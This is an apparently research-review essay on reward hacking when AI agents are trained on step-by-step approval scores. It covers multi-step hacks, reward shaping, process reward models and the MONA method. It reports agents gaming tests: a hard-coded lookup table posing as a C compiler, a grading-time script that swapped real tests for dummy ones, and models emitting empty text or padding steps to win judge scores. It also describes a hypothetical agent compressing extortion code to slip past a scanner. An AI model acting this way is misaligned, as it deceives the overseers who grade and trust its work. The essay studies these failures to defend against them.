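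The guarantee again weakens as the number of steps grows. For a disaster that a single step can cause, 20 steps raise the risk to at most 80 in a million. But if the harm requires a particular sequence of 20 steps, each choice can make its part of the sequence four times as likely, which makes the whole sequence up to 4²⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely. The guarantee therefore gives almost no protection against harm that arises from a combination of steps.

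### What carries over to single steps

The best-of-16 arithmetic and Kwa and colleagues' results about high scores apply to any choice made by score, including the choice of a single step. Skalse and colleagues and Karwowski and colleagues define reward for each action in each situation, as a step score does, so their theorems cover an agent trained on the sum of its approval scores, provided the description of the situation includes everything the overseer considers. Both papers assume a finite number of situations and actions. When Karwowski and colleagues varied the discount factor, agents that gave less weight to later rewards suffered slightly less from Goodhart's law, but the correlation was only 0.07.

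Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues all gave one score to a complete response, so the curves they measured, including the constants, peaks and data limits, may not hold for step scores. Kwa and colleagues' result on drift penalties for language models likewise assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that each new word does nothing but extend that text. In all this work the response ends the episode, so it has no effect on what the judge sees next. But an agent's step changes the files and records it will work with later, and so changes which steps the overseer will have to judge.

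## How can every step be approved and the whole still go wrong?

An agent's early steps affect what the overseer sees later, so a series of steps can score well because of how they fit together, even if the overseer would have rejected the whole plan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes this from the simpler case in which one bad action wins approval by itself.

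They define a single-step reward hack as an undesired action that receives a high reward. In a multi-step reward hack, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return, and it needs at least two steps to do so, none of which is enough alone. The billing agent's special case for customer 1042 is a single-step hack if the overseer approves it. Now suppose the agent shortens the test suite at step three, on the reasonable ground that it runs slowly. At step nine it submits a faulty repair, and the overseer approves it because the remaining tests pass. The agent needs both steps to earn the high return, because shortening the suite earns little on its own and the full suite would have caught the fault.

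The distinction depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If the agent submitted both changes together, this would be a single-step hack, and the overseer would see the changes side by side. Making steps longer doesn't always help, though. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a sequence of steps is harder to judge than a single step of the same length, because the agent can react to what happens in between, but they add that a very long or consequential single step is also very hard to judge.

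Approved steps can also add up to a bad result without any multi-step hack, for instance through many losses that are each too small to notice. The cause matters because crediting each step only with its own approval removes only some of these problems.

### Making later approval easier to get

Suppose the shop wants a program that picks out billing errors from customer complaints. An agent first chooses the test data, then adjusts the program to perform as well as possible on that data and reports the accuracy. The agent can choose a broad sample of complaints or a narrow one, such as complaints from a web form where customers have already ticked a category. The overseer slightly prefers the broad sample but sees nothing wrong with the narrow one. The overseer then gives the report a score equal to its stated accuracy.

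| Test data | Approval for the choice of data | Approval for the report | Summed approval | True accuracy on all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Narrow | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.75 | 0.50 |

The agent never lies, since the program does get 95% of the web-form complaints right. If the overseer rejects any step that scores below 0.65, every step in the table passes. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would make things worse, because it would block only the honest report of 70%.

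Suppose the agent starts by choosing each kind of data half the time. The average summed approval is 1.65, with narrow data 0.10 above it and broad data 0.10 below. Training on the sum therefore makes the narrow choice more common, even though the overseer liked that choice less when the agent made it. If training credits the choice only with its own approval, the average is 0.825 and broad data scores 0.025 above it, so the broad choice becomes more common.

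Discounting later rewards does not help much unless it is severe. Narrow data has the higher return whenever

0.80 + 0.95γ > 0.85 + 0.70γ

which holds for any discount factor above 0.2. At a γ of 0.9, narrow data wins by about 1.66 to 1.48.

Replacing the sum with the lowest score does not help here either. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that summing step scores is a primary cause of reward hacking with process reward models, and that using the minimum of future rewards instead reduces it substantially. The minimum stops an agent from making up for one bad-looking step with many good-looking ones. But the narrow trajectory has no bad-looking step. Its lowest score is 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the broad one, so the minimum also favours narrow data.

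When the choice of data comes immediately before the report, as it does here, a sensible overseer would solve the problem by marking the report down, because 95% on web-form complaints is not 95% on all complaints. This is much less likely to work if the agent made the choice 200 steps earlier, with a plausible explanation, and the overseer now sees a tidy report with a high number. An early step can also lead to unfamiliar kinds of work, where the overseer's scores are generally less reliable.

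Crediting the choice only with its own approval works in this example because the overseer already preferred broad data, by just 0.05, and did not have to foresee the misleading report. If the overseer had instead preferred the narrow data, perhaps because it was cheaper to label, training would have favoured it under either method, and the choice would have been a single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues produced a similar pattern in a language model, which learned to write correct but trivial tests before writing the code that had to pass them.

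### Losses too small to notice

Suppose the finished billing program is worth 1, and a reviewer who checks each change notices a loss of quality only if it exceeds 0.05. The agent often copies a block of code when it could have reused the original, and each copy makes the program harder to maintain, which lowers its value by 0.02. After fifty such steps, the program has lost its entire value without the reviewer objecting to any of them.

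In general, if a reviewer misses losses of up to δ per step, then n steps can lose up to n·δ unnoticed, so doubling the number of steps means halving δ to keep the same limit on the total loss. To guarantee that fifty steps lose no more than 0.1 in total, the reviewer would have to notice any loss above 0.002, a threshold 25 times smaller than the one in the example.

These losses add up because they are all in the same direction, whereas random gains and losses would mostly cancel. Training can cause this whenever the harmful habit also raises the score. For example, copying a block of code gets a feature working sooner, and the score goes up because the overseer sees a working feature.

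The fifty copied blocks are better described as fifty small single-step hacks than as one multi-step hack, because no block needs any of the others. Crediting each step only with its own approval therefore doesn't help, since the reviewer overlooks the 0.02 loss when approving each step. Reviewing steps in batches might help, because three copies together lose 0.06, which is above the reviewer's threshold. But this assumes the reviewer can judge a large change as finely as a small one, which is optimistic because large changes are harder to read.

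Coding agents show this kind of gradual decay. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models build programs in stages, extending their own earlier code at each stage to meet new requirements. It measured verbosity, the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated, and structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in functions that are already complex. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of runs and erosion in 77%. In a code-search tool, for example, one function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth stage, with a branch for every kind of rule. When prompts asked for better code, the agents' initial code was cleaner, but quality then declined just as fast.

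Test pass rates can stay stable while code deteriorates in this way, so a reviewer who relied on pass rates might well have approved each stage. However, Orlanski and colleagues did not test this with reviewers or train the agents on approval. Their results make it plausible that small losses accumulate over long coding work, but do not show that approval training makes this worse.

Other long tasks go wrong in larger jumps. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them again. They compared the result with the original document. After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. The paper describes the errors as "sparse but severe"; spread evenly, the damage would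 be about 1.4% per edit. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.05 could catch many such errors by checking every edit, but spot checks would be less useful because most edits would look fine.

### Bonuses for motion instead of progress

Researchers met another version of the problem in the 1990s with reward shaping, the practice of giving a learning agent extra rewards along the way to a distant goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and ride it to a target. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving towards the target and did not punish it for driving away. The rider learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned rewards on the half of each circle that approached the target and lost nothing on the other half.

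Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are immune to this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every situation s. For the bicycle, Φ might be higher the closer the rider is to the target. The bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ by action a is then

F(s, a, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ at 1, the bonus is simply the change in potential. If the rider goes from s₁ to s₂ to s₃ and back to s₁, the bonuses add up to

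[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the loop earns no net bonus. With γ below 1, the discounted bonuses over n steps add up to γⁿ·Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀). As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so no route earns more bonus than any other in the long run.

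Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example without discounting. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and moving from the last position to the goal earns 100, so a direct trip earns 97. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal along the row, the direct trip earns 106. However, a move forward then earns 2 and a move back loses only 1, so each round trip gains 1 point and the agent does best by going back and forth for as long as possible.

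The fix is to assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal. Moves forward still earn the extra 3, but moves back now lose an extra 3. A round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonuses, and the direct trip still earns 106.

Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form never change which policies are best. They also proved that any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that did not come from a potential.

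Approval scores usually don't measure how much each step changes the value of the whole project. If the overseer rated the project before and after each step and gave the difference as the score, undoing a step would lose the agent as much as doing it had earned. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot do this because they are never negative. If an overseer gives 0.7 for adding a check to a billing program and later gives 0.7 for removing the same check as redundant, the agent has earned 1.4 for leaving the program as it was. The agent can also raise its total without undoing anything, by taking more steps. Twenty mediocre steps at 0.7 add up to 14, while ten good ones at 0.9 add up to 9. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained on mathematics often add correct but unnecessary steps.

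*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar risk for present-day agents. One of its rewards depends on a judge model's verdict that the agent repeatedly tried to fix a problem and retry. An agent could earn this reward by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. As a safeguard, the paper proposes programmed checks for patterns such as repeated or empty commands. Each check can lower a step's reward but never raise it, so the agent cannot earn rewards from the checks themselves.

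Requiring approval to come from a potential would stop the agent from gaining by going in loops, but it would also remove most of what made step-by-step approval attractive. Over a finished task without discounting, all the intermediate ratings cancel, and the return is the overseer's rating of the final state minus the rating of the starting state. This is an outcome reward given in instalments. Ng and colleagues keep their guarantee by treating every ending as the same situation with a single potential, but then the bonuses can only speed up learning. They cannot change which policy is best, so they cannot make the agent prefer the overseer's idea of good work. A potential would not fix the test-data example either, because an overseer who trusts the reported number will rate a project with 95% accuracy above one with 70%, even if the intermediate ratings cancel.

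Crediting each move only with its own reward stops the circling. In Klassen's row of positions, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so a rider that considers only the next reward goes straight to the goal. But this would not stop an agent from rerunning a test instead of making a risky but useful repair if the overseer scored the rerun at 0.7 and the repair at 0.6.

### Evidence from long software tasks

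Two benchmarks from 2026 tested coding agents on much longer tasks. Both measured how agents game automatic tests rather than an overseer's approval, and neither involved training on step scores. Their results apply to approval only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close in places.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as the written specification said users would need them. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. A correct program would show no difference, since a reference version of each program passed both sets of tests.

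Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the size of the program, but some did much worse on the hidden tests. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points among programs whose reference version had under 10,000 lines. Among those with more than 25,000, it was 100 points, so at least one program passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap, a measure of how bad the bad runs were, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

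In the most striking case, the task was to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. The agent built a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

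Such deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical failure was a database program that filtered, joined and grouped records in separate pieces of code. Each piece passed its own tests, but the pieces shared no information, so the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had created. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

The database is close to what one would fear from step-by-step approval, because every part passed inspection but the parts did not work together. But calling the whole gap reward hacking, as Zhao and colleagues do, seems too strong. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which suggests that some agents could not build a program whose parts worked together. Adding combined tests to the visible set cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but widened the compiler's by 25 points. The results show that checking parts separately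 can become much less informative as a project grows, but not that an overseer would miss the same faults. Someone reading the database code could notice that the pieces shared nothing, which a test of one feature cannot reveal.

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 combinations of model and agent software on 20 tasks, five times each, with time limits of two to ten hours. They used a language model to help search the records of all 1,300 runs for attempts to cheat. Agents attempted an exploit in 13.8% of runs and submitted one in 10.2%. The submission rate ranged from 26% for GPT-5.5 to zero for MiniMax M2.7. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 submitted exploits, so none earned any reward.

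Several attempts took more than 30 or 40 steps. One task was to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, in the programming language Rust. Passing required at least 3,000 successful tests and no failures. After about 25 steps, one agent concluded that it could not complete the task honestly. It wrote a script that would run during grading, after the grader had restored the original tests. The script emptied the real tests and inserted 3,005 dummy ones. The benchmark's integrity checks detected the tampering and set the reward to zero.

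The many steps are evidence that agents will put sustained effort into an exploit, but they do not make it a multi-step hack in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. Much of that effort may go into finding a weakness that a single edit then exploits. An overseer who read the Kubernetes script would probably have rejected it on sight, so the script is poor evidence that a series of acceptable-looking steps can hide a bad plan.

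The defences' perfect record may overstate how well they worked, because the audit finds only exploits that leave traces. A successful exploit that left none would have counted as an honest pass, so Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. The defences also relied on the grader being able to keep hidden tests sealed until the end, compare tools with known originals and rebuild the testing code from scratch. An overseer scoring step 40 has none of these safeguards and has to judge the step using files and reports that the agent's previous 39 steps helped to produce.

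## What happens when models are trained on step scores from a learned judge?

Several research groups have trained language models directly on a learned judge's step scores. Most used mathematics problems, where the correct final answer gives an independent check. In many of these runs, the judge's scores rose while the share of correct answers stagnated or fell. In others, training on step scores worked at least as well as training on outcomes. The results depended on the judge's quality and the formula that turned its scores into a reward.

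### Building a step judge

A process reward model usually starts out as an ordinary language model. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) took a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, and trained the modified model on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels. It scored 57.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first error in a solution or confirm that there is none. That was a point above the previous best, but still well short of a perfect score.

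Labels from sampled continuations are cheaper, but they measure a step's value rather than its correctness. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* draws this distinction, where value means the step's expected contribution to a right final answer. Value can be high for a wrong step if the model usually recovers from it, or low for a correct step if the model rarely reaches the right answer from there.

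A third method uses a language model to write the labels. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, and took a majority vote on every step. A smaller model trained on about 63,000 of these checks scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. When the checker could see the correct answer, the resulting judge scored slightly lower, at 66.4. Knowing the answer had led the checker to pass flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and to fail sound steps in solutions that didn't. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

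### Turning step scores into a reward

If a solution has n steps with scores r₁ to r_n, there are three common ways to get a single reward R from them:

- Last step: R = r_n
- Sum: R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n
- Minimum: R = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_n)

The last step's score suits a judge that estimates the chance of success, because that estimate covers the whole solution. If the judge checks for errors instead, the minimum score is more suitable, because one error can invalidate a proof.

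A solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 earns 0.8 if the reward is the last score, 2.8 if it is the sum and 0.2 if it is the minimum. If the model adds a harmless step worth 0.9 before the end, the sum rises to 3.7 and the other two rewards stay the same. If it stops after the first step, all three rewards become 0.9, which is lower than before for the sum but higher for the other two. So the sum favours padding, while the last score and the minimum can favour stopping early.

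Most of the studies below then use a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The method usually divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of rewards in the group, so tiny differences can matter if the rewards are otherwise equal.

### High scores without right answers

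In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on step scores alone, using problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. They ran the training with two publicly available judges, using the last score from a Skywork judge and the lowest score from a Qwen judge. The abstract sums up the result as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two runs failed in different ways.

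With the Skywork judge, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The model had learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. With the Qwen judge, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

To see how much of the Skywork reward came from style, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing cut it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems hardly changed.

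Other tests in the paper point to weaknesses in the judges. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into ordinary solutions, a larger Skywork judge lowered its score by only 0.15 on average. The Qwen judge did much better, lowering its score by 0.78. But when they deleted the question, the Qwen judge's score fell by just 0.07, so its score hardly depended on whether the solution answered a question.

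The Qwen judge was asked to find errors, and it was right that the empty sentence contains none. But nothing in the reward measured progress towards an answer. Using the minimum step score as the reward makes this worse. If a judge independently accepts each sound step 95% of the time, a sound ten-step solution avoids any low score only about 60% of the time, while a single harmless sentence does so 95% of the time.

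These runs are close to a worst case. A model this small can solve hardly any AIME problems, so it had almost no way to raise its score by actually solving them. Tiwari and colleagues also did not train the model on outcome rewards for comparison, and that training might not have helped either.

### Why summed scores taught a model not to solve problems

Cheng and colleagues compared the sum of the step scores with their minimum, using the same judge, on about 8,000 competition problems. The table shows one solution from their training. It has three steps that they call thinking, then six steps of actual solution, some of them wrong. The judge gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong.

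| Step | Kind | Judge's score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
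| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Under the sum, each step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. The thinking steps get more credit than any solution step, even though the solution fails and the judge gave two of its steps high scores. Training on these credits made thinking steps more common and solution steps rarer, until the model produced only thinking steps.

The minimum rule finds the worst step, w, and gives step t the credit

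G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The failure now also counts against the thinking steps, so the model can't gain reward by thinking and then stopping before it writes a solution it would get wrong, unless the judge misses that it stopped. In training, Cheng and colleagues used a smoothed version that multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores.

Training with the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

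At step 270, however, using the minimum also failed. The model began answering problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the judge gave these answers high scores. The judge processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless first step can't reflect the fact that nothing follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone, and they consider it inevitable with judges of this design.

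### Splitting steps and merging them

Some gaming exploits the step count and would work even if every one of the judge's verdicts were correct. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward that combined the share of steps the judge marked correct with its verdict on the whole solution:

R = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

Here k of the n steps are correct, and y is 1 if the judge accepts the solution and 0 otherwise. The model learned to break simple arithmetic into trivial pieces. A problem it solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later.

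If 3 of 19 steps are wrong, 84% are correct. If the model splits the correct steps until the solution has 39 steps, the same 3 errors leave 92% correct. This raises the reward by only about 0.03. But if the judge gives all 16 attempts at a problem the same verdict y, it cancels out, and training magnifies whatever small differences remain.

Another formula produced the opposite behaviour. It gave each correct step a reward of 1/K and each incorrect step −1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution. Training compared each reward with the average over all steps in all 16 solutions. If most solutions have ten correct steps, a typical step earns 0.1, so an ordinary correct step is about average and gets almost no credit. A solution written as one correct step earns 1, and Rahman and colleagues' model learned to write its solutions this way. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions by their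 average score per step, and their model also learned to write a single, enormous step.

Another trick did depend on the judge's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues at first set no rules for answer format. The model learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. The judge gave full marks for the added solution, while accuracy on real tests fell to nearly zero. Requiring exactly one final answer, with nothing after it, stopped this.

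### Ritual retries by tool-using agents

Agents can also game a judge through their actions. *Lean4AgenticRL* (October 2026) divides a software task into stages, such as reproducing a bug or verifying a repair, and rewards each stage that meets its stated goals. When a program cannot check a goal, a judge model decides whether it was met.

To test whether the programmed penalties for repeated or empty commands mattered, the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter agent with and without them. Without the penalties, the agent learned to game the judge's scores by rerunning read-only commands and using the echo command, which only prints text. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model, while the agent trained with penalties almost never repeated commands in this way. The agent trained without penalties solved 49.4% of the issues in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real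 software problems, compared with 56.0% for the agent trained with them.

The agent without penalties still improved on its starting point of 44.0%, probably because outcomes had the larger weight in its reward. An attempt earns 1 for success or −1 for failure. Each stage then adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one. Before penalties, a step in a successful attempt earns at least 0.5, and a step in a failed attempt earns at most −0.8. Ritual retries could therefore raise the reward for a failed attempt, but not above the reward for a successful one.

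The penalties cover only patterns that someone thought to list, such as the third consecutive run of the same command. An agent that found an unlisted pattern would not be penalized for it.

### When step scores matched or beat outcome rewards

With the minimum rule, Cheng and colleagues' step scores worked about as well as rewards for correct final answers. Combining the two worked better still, even though only a tenth of the problems had known answers.

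| Model | Before training | Outcome rewards | Step scores only | Step scores plus some known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The figures are averages over five benchmarks. The paper gives 49.3% for the first model's step scores, but the five results it lists average 48.3%. Training with step scores was also faster, and reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps. The known answers prevented the late collapse into "Thank you", but most of the first model's extra five points came from one benchmark.

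These results come from the best version of each model saved during training. For the model trained on step scores alone, that version came from before the judge's reward stopped tracking correct answers. Finding it required checking real accuracy, because choosing by step scores would have led to a later, worse version.

Rahman and colleagues trained a model using a judge that had itself been trained without any correct answers. The model reached 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for outcome rewards. The reward was the judge's final verdict on the whole solution, so the result supports using judges that examine steps but doesn't test step scores as rewards. A variant also used the step verdicts. It removed credit from steps the judge marked wrong in solutions it rated well, and removed blame from steps it marked right in solutions it rated poorly. On three benchmarks,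 this variant reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone and 38% for outcome rewards. However, the model again inflated its step count unless the researchers penalised extra steps.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) reports gains from a better judge, which was trained against another model that wrote wrong steps meant to look right. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with this judge reached 86.8% accuracy on one benchmark, compared with 83.0% with an ordinary step judge and 80.0% with outcome rewards.

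These successes are not yet typical. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* concludes that step judges are often better for choosing among finished solutions, but their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where using them may lead to severe reward hacking.

### Checking step scores against outcomes

Outcome rewards give no guidance when every attempt at a problem fails. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a small model failed all its attempts on 45.6% of the problems in one training set and on 82.9% in a harder one. Its method uses outcome rewards whenever some attempts succeed and others fail. It uses the step judge only when all attempts fail, crediting each step with the sum of its own and later scores, relative to the average for that problem.

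When the researchers trained the small model on the product of the judge's step scores without this outcome check, it solved 31.2% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Adding the check raised this to 71.0%, about the same as training on outcome rewards alone (71.1%). The full VeriGate method reached 72.1%. Over six benchmarks, it averaged 27.8%, compared with 24.8% for standard outcome training and 26.6% for an improved version of it, so the step scores themselves helped only modestly.

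The method also relies on the judge for the hardest problems, but Agrawal and colleagues found that the judge's scores are less closely related to correctness on harder problems. They prove that a trick gains nothing if it raises all of a problem's summed credits by the same amount. Their proof does not cover a trick that adds a little to every step's score, which raises the sums for early steps more because those sums include more later scores.

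A different design counts the quality of the process only when the outcome is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, applied it to judge models that compare two responses and write a critique. With only two possible verdicts, a judge can easily guess correctly, and in their tests 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. Their reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and

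R = 1 + λ · R_process

for a right one, where R_process is 1 if the critique makes much the same main points as a human critique and 0 otherwise, and λ is between 0 and 1. This consistently beat outcome rewards alone. A judge cannot earn anything with a fine critique and a wrong verdict, so empty but agreeable text no longer pays. Wang and colleagues did not test the formula on agents that work through many steps.

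The two designs would treat the billing agent's special case for customer 1042 differently. Suppose the special case and an honest repair both pass the tests, while other attempts fail. VeriGate would give both successes the same credit without consulting the step judge. Under a reward like Wang and colleagues', the special case would earn 1, and the repair could earn up to 1 + λ if the judge recognised it as better work. Neither design could mark the special case as a failure, because it passes the tests.

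### The judge or the formula?

Step splitting and merging come almost entirely from the formula for combining step scores, since it would reward them even with a perfect judge. The formula also affected how soon Cheng and colleagues' runs failed: with the same judge, the run using the sum failed at training step 25 and the run using the minimum failed at step 270. The minimum run failed because the judge could not recognise an empty answer, so the better formula only delayed failure.

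No formula for combining step scores was best in every study. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a model without any outcome check, it solved 31.2% of the GSM8K problems if they multiplied the step scores, but 67.7% if they credited each step with the sum of its own and later scores. Yet a different form of summing wrecked training in Cheng and colleagues' work.

Better judges also helped, though it is hard to tell in advance which judge is better. With the same reward formula, Rahman and colleagues found that training with a judge that explained its verdicts led to 41.1% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 34.0% for one that didn't. Yet the judge that explained its verdicts had scored slightly lower on ProcessBench, 65.7 against 67.5. This fits Raychev and colleagues' finding that a judge's accuracy on fixed data is a poor guide to how well it works in training, although in their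 creative-writing experiments the judges that reasoned did worse.

The ability of the model being trained may also matter. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the step scores ruined the 1.5-billion-parameter model but barely hurt one with 7 billion, which solved 92.0% of GSM8K compared with 92.3% under outcome rewards. A model that can solve the problems can earn high scores without gaming the judge. No study here varied the judge, the formula and the model together, so their relative contributions are still unknown. The evidence suggests that bad formulas cause the fastest collapses, and that weak judges cause training on step scores alone to fail even with a better formula.

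Agrawal and colleagues also tested a version of VeriGate that credits each step only with its own score. It averaged 25.3% over the six benchmarks, 2.5 points lower than the version that adds later scores. Both versions used the judge only when every attempt had failed, so the comparison roughly indicates how much ignoring later scores reduces accuracy, but not how much gaming it prevents.

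## Does crediting each step only with its own approval remove the incentive?

Crediting a step only with its own reward removes the incentive to set up later rewards, but by itself it also removes most of the incentive to prepare. Training would never reinforce reading a manual, because reading it earns nothing at the time. Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), restores the incentive to prepare by having an overseer score each step partly on how useful it is likely to be later. Training credits the step with that score and with nothing that happens afterwards.

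Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice the hack. MONA is meant for hacks that nobody notices. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the ground lit by a spotlight at night. Research on better oversight aims to increase the range of strategies people can evaluate, whereas MONA aims to remove the agent's incentive to go outside that range. MONA relies on two assumptions, that people can judge a single action more easily than a long series of them and that a hack that fits into one action usually does less harm. Developers can help make the second assumption true by choosing steps small enough that no single one has a large effect.

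### The two objectives

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to pick the action at step t with the highest expected return:

r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

MONA drops every term after the first and splits that one in two:

I_t + A_t

Here I_t is the immediate reward the task gives for the action, such as a point for a passing test. A_t is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The distinction is mainly conceptual. Farquhar and colleagues used a single score for each step in their experiments with language models, without separating the two parts.

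An agent can learn to act with the future in mind in two ways. In ordinary training, actions that led to high rewards become more common, whether or not anyone understands why they worked. Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-optimization". MONA allows only "foresight-via-reward", in which an action becomes more common because the overseer expected it to help. The agent may still act on long plans, including ones the overseer would not have thought of, as long as it can explain why the next step is good.

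The approval has to be a forecast. The overseer can think for a long time, consult others or read the agent's own explanation, but must not wait to see how the action turns out. Approval based on observed or simulated outcomes can restore the original incentive.

### What changes in the training update

Suppose the billing agent first writes a small test that reproduces the double charge, then edits the loop that creates invoices, and finally submits the repair. The first two steps earn no immediate reward, but the overseer approves of them. The submission earns 1 because the repair works. With no discounting, the same rewards lead to different credits:

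| Step | Immediate reward | Approval | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the double charge | 0 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Edit the invoice loop | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Submit the repair | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the repair had failed, the ordinary credits would have dropped to 1.3, 0.6 and 0. Under MONA, only the last credit would have changed, because the first two steps receive 0.7 and 0.6 however the task ends. A later success therefore cannot reinforce them, whether the agent achieved it honestly or by a trick.

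The change to the training program is small. The agent attempts whole tasks as usual. The program then cuts each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, adds the approval to the reward if it is not already included, and runs a standard policy gradient algorithm on these episodes.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the effect with an agent trained to make a profit using a computer. The agent stumbles on extortion by email, but a scanner that checks outgoing code catches the malicious code. Ordinary training would reinforce compressing the code if the agent ever happened to try it, because the scanner would miss the compressed code and the extortion would make money. Under MONA, the compression step would have to earn approval by itself, and an overseer who has never thought about evading scanners has no particular reason to score compressed code higher. The argument fails if the overseer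 likes compression for some innocent reason, such as smaller files.

### What the theorem proves

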